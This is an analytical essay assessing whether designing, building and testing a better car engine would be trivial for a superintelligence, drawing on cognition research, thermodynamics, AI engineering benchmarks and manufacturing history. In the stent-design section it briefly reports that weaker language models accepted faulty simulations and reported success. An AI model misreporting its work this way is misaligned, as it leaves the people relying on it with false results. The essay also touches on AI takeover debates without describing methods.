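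This criticism applies mainly to the social results. If upbringing explains part of the children's lead, the inborn difference is smaller than it looks and culture matters even more. But the chimpanzees were 3 to 21 years old and the children were toddlers, so despite the tie on the physical tests, humans may have an inborn advantage that appears only later, since a four-year-old would probably manage the stick.

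Other animals do surprisingly well on the same tests. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that the results of 18 macaques and baboons were largely comparable with those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports much the same for ravens. Either these animals are closer together than Yudkowsky's line suggests, or the tests are too coarse to separate them. Either way, the tests don't provide the measurements that the line would need.

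### Individual intelligence and accumulated culture

Adult humans can build engines, unlike chimpanzees. Much of the enormous difference between the toddlers tested in 2007 and the engineers they might become comes from cumulative culture, the store of knowledge and tools to which each generation adds. Like chimpanzees, the first people with modern brains could not have built an engine. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills.

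Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, attributes the success of our species to a collective intelligence that grows out of people's cultural and social natures in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). A profile of Henrich by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, includes one of his examples. The British explorer John Franklin and 128 officers and crew died in the 1840s after ice trapped their ships near King William Island, in a part of the Arctic where Inuit had lived for centuries. The sailors were no less intelligent than the Inuit, but they did not know how to live there.

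The same issue arises in Alexander's comparison with lions. The *Superintelligence FAQ* considers the objection that a single person among lions, without materials for making weapons, would be torn to pieces. Alexander replies that a superintelligence would have all of human civilisation and technology to use. That answers the objection, but it also means that people's advantage over lions comes not only from intelligence but also from things other people invented and made, such as rifles and fences.

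Other animals also learn from each other, so culture does not completely separate humans from them. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which chimpanzees learned from others a skill they had failed to work out for themselves. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* reports a similar result for insects. According to *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees* (2025), humans differ mainly in copying more accurately and in experimenting, inventing and spreading inventions more often and faster.

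No one can neatly split the human advantage into a share for intelligence and a share for culture, because each depends on the other. A person without culture invents very little, and a chimpanzee raised in a human home does not learn engineering. But the gap between a chimpanzee's stick and a car engine is the result of thousands of years of work by millions of people, so it does not show how much one better mind could do in a short time.

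Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, makes a similar point about the present. He describes new machines as designed by a huge system of tools in which human ingenuity is one component. Elsewhere he imagines that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Their cars would go no faster, and their machines would use as much energy as before. People might improve the machines more quickly, but they would have to start with the ones they had.

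A superintelligence would not have to repeat the thousands of years of cultural learning, because it could learn from everything people have written about engines. It could also build up its own culture much faster, since copies of an AI can share what they learn almost at once and without the errors people make when they copy each other. Franklin's crew had no comparable way to learn what the Inuit knew. However, much of what engineers know has never been written down, and the copies could build up shared theories only as fast as someone could test them.

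### Whether people can already understand everything

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the comparison with animals. He thinks humans can understand anything that can be understood, so no mind could surpass people the way people surpass ants.

Deutsch's argument, which he explained in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch* (2022), covers both hardware and ideas. On hardware, he argued that a brain is a universal computer, meaning that it could run any program given enough time and memory. Its only hardware limits are therefore speed and memory, and people could remove them by adding the same technology to their own thinking that a faster machine used.

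The part about ideas appears in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes at length. Deutsch is answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that human brains may be unable to understand some parts of reality, just as chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory. Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can help them, as pencil and paper always have. If they lack something no equipment could supply, they could never explain part of the world, and he regards believing this as no better than believing in the supernatural. He guesses that every true AI would also be a universal explainer, and so a person.

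A more modest version of this view is that the advantages people list for a superintelligence, such as speed, memory and many copies, would make it better at the kind of thinking people already do, but wouldn't give it a new kind. This version doesn't assume that people can understand everything.

More than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey and struggled to find the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asked Deutsch whether all of them could learn to explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless their brains were damaged, and that they lacked something more like a culture or a language. He compared them to his own relatives, who had to learn new languages quickly after being forced to migrate. Patel then cited studies in which the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families had a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch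 suggested that adults might treat such twins alike because of some unknown trait they share. That could be true, but he offered no evidence that such a trait exists.

The replies in the forum discussion are harder to answer. One commenter pointed out that a universal computer needs infinite memory, which neither brains nor AIs have. Limited memory restricts the ideas a mind can hold, and therefore what it can understand as well as how fast it can think. A defender of Deutsch replied that people can make more memory whenever they need it. But as another commenter argued, a notebook lets a person calculate more without necessarily understanding more. A small child could follow every step of a calculation about semiconductors without having any idea what it was for. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, adds that all computers are equivalent only if one ignores time and memory, and that in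 practice differences in speed can be a matter of life and death.

Who is right hardly matters for engines, because Deutsch's claim is about what people could eventually understand, while the triviality claim is about how much effort a task takes. A person could multiply two 1,000-digit numbers with a pencil, but it would take weeks, and a phone can do it almost instantly. People already understand engines well enough to improve them, so a superintelligence would not need ideas beyond human reach. It could do the same kind of thinking as a human engineer and still finish the design in an hour.

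Deutsch's argument is a stronger objection to premise 3. If he is right, a superintelligence could always explain its design to a patient human engineer, which nobody can do with a chimpanzee. People might also keep up by using the same computers, if they got access to them in time.

### Intelligence without a single scale

The views described so far all rank minds from less to more intelligent. Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, thinks there is no such ranking. He challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is bad at nearly everything people do well. For Kelly, intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, and "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He also expects trade-offs. Machines as a group can beat people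 at every physical task, but no single machine can beat an average person at all of them, and he predicts the same for minds.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make this argument more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments and no correct way to weight them, so equally reasonable scoring systems will rank the same minds differently.

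Two rankings of the same agents can disagree without either being mistaken, because they can weight skills differently. Suppose one agent scores 9 for design and 2 for handling objects, and a rival scores 4 and 6. The first agent wins by 11 to 10 if both skills count equally, but loses by 16 to 13 if handling counts double.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", with superhuman skill in some areas, subhuman performance in others, and sudden errors that hardly any person would make. They mention image-recognition systems that work well on ordinary photographs but can be fooled by changes people can't see. Such errors don't prove that a system is stupid, just as optical illusions don't prove that people are. Nor does a high score on an IQ test show that an AI has the other abilities that tend to go with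 a high score in people. They consider an AI with this mixed profile much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms people at virtually everything.

In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares accept that intelligence is not one quantity, that capabilities can run into bottlenecks, and that gains in intelligence do not always bring gains in power. But they point out that animal intelligence has no single scale either, and humans are still obviously far ahead of chimpanzees. An AI could likewise have gaps and limitations and be just as far ahead of humans.

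Their reply succeeds against Kelly's claim that the phrase is meaningless. In the small example, an agent that scored 9 for design and 7 for handling would beat the rival under every scoring system, because it is better at both. Bostrom defines superintelligence in almost exactly this way, as a system far ahead in virtually all domains. Such a system would rank first unless the scoring gave most of the weight to its few weaknesses. The lack of a single scale therefore does not make superintelligence impossible or incoherent.

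The lack of a single scale does weaken some of the arguments for premise 3. Without a scale, no one could measure the distance between chimpanzees and humans and then add the same distance above humans. Progress in one ability is also weaker evidence of progress in the others. The reply by Yudkowsky and Soares also concerns who would win a conflict, which matters for premise 5. Being far ahead overall does not make every task easy. People can dominate squirrels without being able to remember where thousands of acorns are, but a person who needed to find the acorns would still have a hard time.

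Kelly's prediction about trade-offs is weaker than it sounds. A specialised tool often beats a general one, but a general system can build the specialised tool, as people built calculators.

### Uneven abilities in late 2026

AI at the end of 2026 fits the description of strange intelligence well. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. A mind that could do this would seem to belong at least as far to the right as Einstein on Yudkowsky's line.

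The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gives a very different impression. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures the share in which their work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best so far, and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, the model that struggled with mahjong tiles and test tubes. Even the best agent fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects, most of which are presumably far less demanding than a famous problem in mathematics.

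The two results come from different systems, and the tasks differ in more than difficulty. A computer can check a proof line by line, while a freelance client wants work that looks right, opens properly and matches the instructions. Still, nobody who ranked AI on a single scale by its mathematical ability would have predicted the second result.

The weaknesses are also shrinking quickly. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out, so the top score rose more than sixteenfold in about thirteen months. An uneven profile today is therefore poor evidence that AI will always have one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that new weaknesses will turn up as researchers try AI on new kinds of work. The index is an example, since it came out when models were already doing well on many older tests.

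Uneven ability matters a great deal for engines, because an engine project combines many kinds of work. Suppose a project has ten independent stages, all of which must succeed. A system that succeeds 99% of the time at nine of them and 40% of the time at the tenth will complete the project only about 37% of the time. It can retry the tenth stage if someone notices the failure and another attempt takes little time and money. Otherwise people have to do that stage, and the project takes at least as long as they need to finish it. Bostrom's definition, with its phrase "virtually all domains", allows a superintelligence very few such weaknesses, but one of them could be in a skill that engine-making needs.

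## Whether designing a better engine would be trivial

Design is the part of engine-making where intelligence should help most, but physics limits how much better an engine can get.

### What "better" means

Engineers often compare engines by thermal efficiency, the share of the fuel's energy that an engine turns into work at the crankshaft. Buyers also care about power, weight, price, exhaust emissions and how long the engine lasts. These aims conflict. For example, compressing the fuel and air more before they burn raises efficiency, but the hotter gas forms more nitrogen oxides and the higher pressure strains the metal.

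Under the rules in Honda's *2026 Formula 1 Regulations Overview* (2026), a 1.6-litre racing engine produces up to about 400 kilowatts, or 250 kilowatts per litre. HEDGE, a research programme funded by 26 car-industry companies, aims for only 75 kilowatts per litre, according to the website Hug Your Engine. But HEDGE also aims for 45% efficiency and very low emissions, and a family car's engine has to last for years rather than several race weekends. The racing rules also cap the compression ratio at 16, down from 18, and remove a device that recovered energy from exhaust heat. An engine built without those two restrictions would probably be more efficient but illegal to race.

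Other buyers have other priorities. The US Army's targets include engines that give off less heat, since an armoured vehicle has little room for radiators (National Academies, *Powering the U.S. Army of the Future*, 2021). Toyota still has three decades of reliability data from real roads (newmobility.news, *Geely outclasses Toyota's hybrids with world record in thermal efficiency*, 2026), which a new design cannot have, however good it is. Kant (2025) says more generally, in *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio*, that many valid engineering designs can meet the same requirements and still differ in price, upkeep and complexity.

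One engine is better than another for every buyer only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If today's engines fall short of what current materials allow, such designs exist and a superintelligence could look for them. Once no such design is left, improving one measure makes another worse, and the designer has to know, for example, how much durability the buyer would give up for lower fuel bills.

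### What physics leaves to gain

The ideal Otto cycle is a simplified model of a petrol engine. A piston compresses a gas, the gas receives heat while its volume stays constant, it expands and pushes the piston back, and then it gives up its remaining heat at constant volume. Call the temperature T₁ before compression, T₂ after compression, T₃ after heating and T₄ after expansion. The heat that goes in is proportional to T₃ − T₂ and the heat that leaves is proportional to T₄ − T₁, so the efficiency is

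η = 1 − (T₄ − T₁) / (T₃ − T₂)

Compressing the gas by a ratio r multiplies its temperature by r^(γ−1), and expanding it again divides the temperature by the same factor. T₃ − T₂ is therefore r^(γ−1) times as large as T₄ − T₁, which gives

η = 1 − r^(1−γ)

Here γ is a property of the gas that determines how much it heats up when compressed. For air at room temperature, γ is about 1.4. With a compression ratio of 10, the efficiency is 1 − 10^(−0.4), or about 60%. Hot burnt gas has a lower γ, so a value of 1.3 gives a more realistic ceiling of about 50%.

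| Compression ratio | Ideal efficiency, γ = 1.4 | Ideal efficiency, γ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 50% |
| 14 | 65% | 55% |
| 20 | 70% | 59% |
| 26 | 73% | 62% |

Each increase in the compression ratio brings a smaller gain than the one before. Real engines develop problems well before the ratio gets very high.

One problem is knock, in which some of the fuel and air ignites on its own before the flame reaches it, which can damage the engine. Slides from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers explain that higher compression makes knock more likely, and that knock limits every modern petrol car engine at high load. *Development of 43% Brake Thermal Efficiency Gasoline Engine* (2021) reports that a compression ratio of 15.5 made knock more likely in an engine from the Chinese car maker BYD. One way to reduce knock is to cool some of the exhaust gas and mix it back in. According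 to Motor1's *This New Engine Is Insanely Efficient*, another Chinese company, Chery, is developing an engine with a compression ratio of 26 and 35% recirculated exhaust gas.

Heat loss is another problem. The engine has to lose some heat, or the metal would fail and the oil would break down. Edwards, Wagner and colleagues (2011), in *Defining engine efficiency limits*, explain that insulating the cylinder produces little extra work at the piston because most of the saved heat leaves through the exhaust. They also note that reducing one loss tends to increase another.

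Friction also grows as the pressure rises. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Summary Report on the Transportation Combustion Engine Efficiency Colloquium Held at USCAR* describes a 2010 meeting of 29 engine experts from industry, universities and US national laboratories. They thought friction starts to outweigh the gains at compression ratios above about 20. Chery's plans suggest that this is not a firm limit.

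Even without knock, heat loss or friction, burning the fuel in the usual way destroys 20–25% of its capacity to do work. The reactions run far from equilibrium, and some of the energy becomes heat that no engine can turn into motion.

### How much better engines could get

Ordinary petrol engines reach 38–45% efficiency at their best operating point, according to News18a's *Chery Unveils Kunpeng Tianqing Hybrid Engine with 48.57% Thermal Efficiency*. Chery's engine reaches 48.57%, but the company was still working on mass production and cost. Geely launched an engine in April 2026 with a peak efficiency of 48.41%, according to DieselNet's *Geely launches new i-HEV intelligent hybrid system with 48.41% peak thermal efficiency* (2026). Dongfeng has reached 48.09%, according to Guessing Headlights' *Move Over, Toyota*. The results from these three Chinese companies are within half a percentage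 point of one another, perhaps because the companies use similar methods.

Engines for other purposes have reached higher thermal efficiencies. Mercedes passed 50% with a Formula 1 engine on a test stand in 2017, up from 44% in 2014, according to Autosport's *Mercedes engine hits remarkable dyno target*. DieselNet's *Weichai launches a 53% BTE heavy-duty diesel engine* (2024) reports 53.09% for a diesel truck engine.

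Most of the experts at the 2010 meeting expected engines with an ordinary piston and crankshaft to reach at most about 60% efficiency, even if cost did not matter. For engines with radically different layouts, their estimates varied widely but were generally below 85%. These were informed opinions, and a superintelligence might find something the experts missed. *Pragmatic Efficiency Limits for Internal Combustion Engines* (Foster, 2014) puts the theoretical maximum at 100%. Carnot's formula for heat engines gives a lower maximum, but it doesn't apply because a car engine takes in fresh air and fuel instead of returning the same gas to its starting state.

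Compared with Geely's 48.41%, these ceilings leave the following gains:

| Efficiency reached | Extra work from the same fuel | Fuel saved for the same work |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24% | 19% |
| 85% | 76% | 43% |
| 100% | 107% | 52% |

No designer, however intelligent, could get much more than twice as much work out of a litre of petrol as Geely's engine does at its best. newmobility.news reports that the thermal efficiency of Geely's hybrid engines rose from 43.32% in 2021 to 48.41% in 2026, which means 12% more work from the same fuel. Going from 48.41% to 60% would be a gain about twice as large.

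A better car could gain more than peak efficiency suggests, because engines often run far from their best operating point. Edwards and colleagues measured a 1.9-litre diesel at 42.3% at its peak but only 25.9% at a typical road load, where friction and pumping gas in and out used a much larger share of the fuel's energy. The 2010 experts thought that matching the engine to the rest of the car could as much as double average efficiency. Hybrid cars have since made some of that gain. Geely's engine, for example, runs only in its most efficient range, and an electric motor does the rest.

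An engine might become much cheaper or last much longer without breaking any law of thermodynamics, so a superintelligence could have more room to improve the price or durability of today's engines than their efficiency.

### Replacing the combustion engine

A superintelligence might decide that a combustion engine is the wrong machine and design an electric motor instead. S&P Global reports that in July 2026 Geely launched a 75-kilogram electric drive, which the company says is 93.8% efficient over a Chinese test cycle. That is far above the highest efficiency any ordinary piston engine can reach.

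But the two percentages are not directly comparable, because the electric figure leaves out the losses in generating the electricity. If a gas-fired power station is 60% efficient, the combined figure is 0.60 × 0.938, or about 56%, and losses in the grid, charger and battery reduce it further. That is still better than most petrol engines, but by much less than the first comparison suggests. Wind and solar power burn no fuel, so fuel efficiency is not a useful measure for them.

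Switching to an electric motor counts as success if the buyer wants a car that uses little energy, but not if the buyer wants to replace the engine in an existing car or refuel in five minutes somewhere without a charger. Choosing a better problem is a sign of intelligence, so it would be unfair to call the switch cheating. But the switch does not make a better combustion engine any easier to design, and it moves much of the difficulty to the battery.

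People have already made the switch to electric cars without superhuman help. Jiang (2026), in *Reframing the global case for Chinese EVs*, reports that six in ten new cars sold in China are electric or plug-in hybrids. Electric cars existed before 1900, but the switch took this long because batteries were too heavy and expensive.

### Ideas, computing and missing data

Engine design starts with choosing how the engine will burn its fuel, how large it will be and how its main parts will be arranged. This step depends mostly on ideas, so a more intelligent designer should have a clear advantage. But engineers already have many ideas that they have not made practical. The 2010 experts, for example, discussed engines whose pistons do not drive a crankshaft and engines that pass their waste heat to a second machine.

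Old ideas can also bring large gains. *Development of a high thermal efficiency heavy-duty engine* describes a demonstration truck engine that reached 49.9% thermal efficiency. More than half of the improvement came from letting the gas expand further than the piston had compressed it, an idea from the 1880s. This example doesn't rule out better ideas that nobody has thought of yet.

Next, engineers simulate how gas flows through the engine and burns, and the main limit here is computing power. The smallest swirls in a cylinder are a few hundredths of a millimetre across, and they affect how fast the flame spreads. Dividing a cube 8 centimetres wide into cells of 0.02 millimetres takes 64 billion cells, and the computer must update each one many thousands of times for each turn of the engine. Engineers therefore use larger cells and approximate what happens inside them. A superintelligence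 could invent better approximations, which would save a lot of computing.

Approximations also need data, because engineers adjust them until they match measurements. A formula that works for ordinary combustion may fail for a new kind. The 2010 experts listed weak simulation tools as a barrier to better engines, along with a shortage of experiments for checking them. Computers have become much faster since then, but the measurements still have to come from experiments.

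Someone also has to set up the simulation correctly. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested whether language models could do this for mechanical problems. The eight best open-weight models wrote simulations that failed to run in 9.9% of tasks. In another 17.1%, the simulation ran but contained a physical error that was hard to detect. These hidden errors are more dangerous because the program still produces a plausible answer. A superintelligence should make far fewer such mistakes, since avoiding them takes mostly knowledge and care.

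A lack of data limits the choice of materials even more. A designer can search a database of known alloys in seconds, but the database may not include how an alloy behaves after a thousand hours of heating and cooling in exhaust gas. Physicists can calculate some properties from the behaviour of atoms instead of measuring them. Wear and cracking are harder to calculate because they depend on tiny flaws and on how the factory treated the metal.

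Finally, engineers adjust the design to get the best result. Computing limits this step if every variant needs a long simulation. For a part with 1,650 adjustable dimensions, the simplex method, a standard optimisation method, needs 1,651 simulations before it can start. At two hours each, run one after another, these would take about four and a half months. A good engineer would not do this, because knowing how parts bend and break rules out most variants in advance.

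### What AI can already design

In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a model of a similar part, a magnesium stent, which is a small mesh tube that a balloon expands to hold an artery open. The metal strains most at the bends in the mesh. Astra had to reduce that strain without narrowing the opening, using more metal or letting the stent shorten more as it expanded. It could change about 1,650 values, but it had only 15 simulations of roughly two hours each, including one of the original design.

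Astra reduced the strain measure by 32%, and its use of the language model cost $19. Tosca, an optimisation program that engineers already use in industry, achieved about a tenth with the same number of simulations and then stopped improving. Tosca makes small changes to the surface of a part, while Astra changed the part's overall proportions first and corrected individual bends later. When Tosca started from a design that Astra had improved, it refined that design well.

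The researchers also tested whether Astra was using the simulations or relying on prior knowledge. When they shuffled the strain results among the bends before giving them to Astra, it predicted the highest strain in the wrong places and no longer aimed its changes at the bends under the most strain. Astra's first idea came from prior knowledge, but its later progress depended on feedback from the simulations.

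This is good evidence that design alone would be trivial, because Astra's knowledge replaced a large amount of computing. The advantage was smaller on a simpler problem with only four values, where a good conventional optimiser was competitive. People had also written the simulation and defined which dimensions Astra could change. Starostina and colleagues had a person write the simulation because weaker models accepted faulty simulations and reported success.

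One of Astra's earlier stent designs reduced strain by 25% in a simpler simulation. Researchers then tested it in a more detailed simulation that Astra had never seen, which also included crimping the stent onto the balloon and damage to the metal. The reduction there was 14%. Nobody built the stent as part of the study, so a physical test could change the figure again.

An engine is a different kind of problem because it has many moving parts. In *Can It Actually Work?* (October 2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues asked four leading models to design 46 kinds of working mechanisms, from clamps to alarm clocks and coin sorters. Each model had one attempt of up to three hours per task, and a physics simulation tested whether the mechanism worked. Together, the models solved 34 of the tasks. The strongest, Fable 5.1, solved only 5 of the 15 most complex ones.

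All four models did worst on mechanisms whose parts have to touch, slide, lock or release. This is a bad sign for engine design, because piston rings, bearings and valves all depend on controlled contact. But better feedback made a large difference. GPT-6 Astra solved 8 tasks when it had simulation tools but had to choose its own tests, and 22 when it had tests suited to each design and a detailed report of what had failed. Grok 4.6 solved 36 tasks, including six that no model had solved in a single attempt, when it had up to eight attempts and could read the records of earlier ones. The failures therefore came partly from a lack of information and time, which a superintelligence could overcome if it had a good simulator.

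In *Superstudent intelligence in thermodynamics*, Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 the same university exam as 90 students in Germany. The exam covered the physics behind engines, and 58% of the students failed. o3 outscored every student in each of three runs, and its scores were among the best the researchers had seen in more than 10,000 similar exams since 1985. It made one major mistake, on the heat properties of a fluid with constant density, and lost a few points on diagrams. About six months earlier, the models the team tested on somewhat easier problems had scored between 41% and 55%.

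The exam shows that o3 could apply thermodynamics to new problems. But each problem included the facts needed to solve it and had a correct answer that the examiners knew. An engine designer has to decide which facts matter and may find that nobody has measured them. Loubet and colleagues call it "bold" to draw conclusions about real engineering from their exam.

Other researchers test designs directly. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) introduced design tasks from nine engineering fields, and a program checks each answer, often by simulating it. In *LLMs for Engineering* (2025), language models designed model rockets in a flight simulator. Models without special training stopped improving before they reached human level. A small model trained in the simulator beat human experts and landed rockets within 12 metres of their targets. This supports the idea that a general system could build its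 own specialised engineering tools, but the small model had learned to design for the simulator, and a real rocket might fly differently.

At least one computer-designed engine has worked outside a simulator. In June 2024 the Dubai company LEAP 71 fired a 3D-printed copper rocket engine that its program Noyron had designed, and it worked on the first attempt. Unlike the language models in these studies, Noyron applies rules that engineers wrote into it, so much of the intelligence in the design was human. The engine also fired for only seconds, while a car engine has to run for thousands of hours.

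### How close the work comes to trivial

If someone asked a superintelligence to cut an existing engine's fuel use slightly, without raising its cost or emissions, the design would almost certainly pass the resource test. Astra's work on the stent cost less than an hour of an engineer's time, and an engine could cost a thousand times as much to design without straining a car company's budget. The design could also pass the learning test, because engineers have decades of data on similar engines. The simulations might take hours or days, so the task would be slower than picking up a pencil even if it took no more effort.

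Reliability is harder to achieve. Geely gained 0.4% in efficiency by reducing friction. If a simulator's predictions of efficiency had random errors of about one percentage point, and it predicted a gain of 0.4 points, a designer who knew nothing else about the new engine could be only about 66% confident that it was more efficient. For a predicted gain of 3 points, the designer could be more than 99% confident. Real simulators are better than this at comparing similar engines, because many of the errors affect both predictions equally and cancel out.

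They cancel much less when the new engine is very different from the old one, as an engine with 60% efficiency probably would be. Such an engine might burn its fuel at pressures and temperatures for which few measurements exist. A superintelligence could guess better than people how the fuel would burn under those conditions, and might produce a promising design within a day. But to be confident that the design would work, it would first have to learn how the fuel actually burns there, which nobody knows yet.

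## Whether building and testing the engine would be trivial

A finished engine design is a set of files. Before a car company can sell the engine, people or robots have to make the parts, run prototypes until something breaks, set up a production line and satisfy regulators. A superintelligence could plan all of this very quickly, but much of the work would still be limited by the speed of furnaces, test stands and ships.

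### From finished design to production

Engineers first build prototypes, largely by hand, and run them on a test stand that measures power, fuel use and emissions. The tests usually reveal faults, so the engineers correct the design and build another batch. Once the engine performs well, they run it for hundreds or thousands of hours to find out what wears or cracks. The company also has to choose suppliers and order tooling, such as moulds for the castings and machines that cut the castings to size. Parts from a production mould can differ slightly from handmade ones, so engines from the production line need their own tests. Regulators then have to approve the engine's emissions.

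According to the National Research Council's *Assessment of Fuel Economy Technologies for Light-Duty Vehicles* (2011), a car maker needs at least two to three years to bring out a new model, and can be that quick only by reusing a lot of earlier engineering. A thoroughly redesigned car takes four to eight years. Engines and transmissions have a development cycle of nearly 15 years, although companies add refinements throughout. This doesn't mean that one engine takes 15 years of work, since companies also keep engines for a long time because new ones need a lot of capital and do less than other features to distinguish one car from another.

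A determined manufacturer can go faster. *Rapid Engine Development System for Internal Combustion Engines* (Stewart, 1994) describes how the engine maker Perkins organised its projects to get from concept to high-volume production within three years.

Aircraft and rocket engines often take longer. NASA's *J-2X Extra* explains that building a rocket engine for testing can take several years, and testing it a couple more. Flying's *EPS Makes Progress on High Performance Diesel Engine* reports that US certification of a completely new aviation design takes around a decade. The diesel engine in that article was also late because its maker ran short of money. *Planning the Development and Qualification Process*, an old paper on military aircraft engines, gives the traditional development time as four years and predicts that new government purchasing rules would lengthen it.

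None of these sources separates the time engineers spent thinking from the time they spent waiting for parts, test results or permission. Whether a superintelligent system would find building and testing the engine trivial depends heavily on that split.

### Steps that faster thinking does not shorten

Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on AI that slightly exceeds human ability, gives the example of a crane operator. The job takes skill, but even the best operator can't lift loads faster than the crane can. Engine projects contain many steps like this, which faster thinking does not shorten. Serial time is the time taken by such steps when they must happen one after another.

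Durability tests are the clearest case. Suppose an engine has to last for 240,000 kilometres. At an average of 80 kilometres an hour, that takes 125 days of nonstop running. Engineers shorten such tests by running the engine at full load and heating and cooling it rapidly. This works for parts that fail from heat and stress, but it may miss other damage, such as rubber seals hardening with age or water collecting in the oil of a car that makes only short trips in winter. To know which shortcuts are safe, engineers need to know how the engine will fail, which is partly what they test a new design to find out.

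Factories are slow to change too. *Contra EY* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes Yudkowsky's view of how quickly an AI could overpower humanity. It quotes a commenter who says an AI could not simply take over a factory and make whatever it liked. Even a highly automated factory makes a specific set of products and needs physical changes to make others. It also relies on people to bring in raw materials and to test or assemble the results. Making a computer chip from raw material takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks, even when all the machinery is in place. The commenter thinks a superintelligence could cut this to perhaps ten weeks, or even one, but somebody would first have to build and install faster machines.

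These delays matter less for a prototype than for mass production. A workshop can cut one crankshaft from a solid bar of steel without ordering a forging die. A superintelligence could therefore have one working engine long before it had a factory making a thousand a day.

### A correct design that nobody could build

In 1765 the Scottish instrument maker James Watt worked out how to make steam engines use much less coal. Existing engines cooled the whole cylinder with water at every stroke to condense the steam. Watt's design condensed it in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot. The idea was right, but the piston had to fit closely enough to keep steam from leaking past it, and nobody could make a large cylinder round enough for that.

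The boring machines of the time held the cutter at the end of a long bar, which sagged and followed any unevenness in the casting. One of Watt's cylinders was 18 inches across, and its diameter varied by three eighths of an inch, or about a centimetre. In the mid-1770s the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine whose bar passed through the cylinder and rested on supports at both ends. Watt's business partner reported that a 50-inch cylinder from this machine was accurate to about the thickness of a shilling. Watt's first commercial engines started work in 1776, eleven years after he had the idea. Poor tools were one reason for the delay, but Watt's first backer also went bankrupt, and Watt had to earn his living as a surveyor.

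A superintelligence in 1765 might have thought of Wilkinson's machine within minutes, because supporting a bar at both ends is a simple idea. People would still have had to build the machine with the tools they had before they could bore the cylinder. If a design needs several new tools, each used to make the next, the building times add up.

Modern machine tools are accurate enough for any ordinary car engine, so manufacturing limits should not prevent a modest improvement. They might prevent a 60% efficient engine if it needed a heat-resistant coating that no factory can yet apply evenly. The designer could avoid the coating by running the engine at a lower temperature, but this would make it less efficient.

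### Know-how that is spread out or unwritten

Read (1958) argued in *I, Pencil* that no single person knows how to make an ordinary pencil. The cedar came from California and Oregon, the graphite from Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), and the clay from Mississippi. The leads had to bake for several hours at 1,850°F. Other people made the loggers' saws and rope and grew their coffee. Even the president of the pencil company supplied only a tiny part of the know-how. Read wanted to show that free markets can organise all this work without anybody in charge.

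Making a car engine takes even more kinds of know-how than making a pencil. But much of what Read described is knowledge spread across many people, and a good deal of it is in manuals and textbooks. A superintelligence could read all of them, or a collective superintelligence could assign a copy of itself to each trade. If it had money, it could also buy parts and materials, as a car company does, without knowing how to mine iron ore. It would have a problem only with parts that no supplier yet knew how to make.

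*Contra EY* also uses Read's pencil to argue that an AI that wanted to survive without people would have to replace a supply chain that employs tens of millions of them. A commenter replied that making a handful of pencils takes far less. Both points are reasonable, because the essay is about an AI that has to do without human help, while under the triviality claim, a superintelligence can hire people.

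Tacit knowledge is a harder problem. This is know-how that people use in their work but have not written down and often cannot state. In 2026 Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, gave the example of Zeiss, a German company that makes mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith says nobody knows how Zeiss does this, including the people who work there. Each employee has a different set of small tricks and may be unaware of some of them, so the knowledge belongs to the organisation as a whole.

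Smith's evidence is indirect. He argues that if a blueprint could capture the method, Chinese hackers would have stolen it, and if a few former employees could explain it, Chinese companies would have paid them millions to do so. Other things could also explain why nobody has copied the mirrors, such as a lack of the special equipment Zeiss uses to measure them. But foundries and machine shops do rely on similar tricks. An experienced foundry worker may know from the look of the molten metal that a casting will be full of tiny holes, without being able to say how they know.

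Tacit knowledge would hardly slow a superintelligence that sent its design to an experienced engine maker, because people with the know-how would do the work. It would matter much more in a new factory staffed by robots, or if the design used a process that nobody had tried. In both cases, somebody would have to gain this know-how by making bad parts and working out what went wrong.

### Amdahl's law and a 48-month engine programme

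Suppose an engine programme takes 48 months, with 24 spent on thinking and 24 on building and testing steps that must happen one after another. The even split is only an illustration. If thinking took no time, the programme would still take 24 months.

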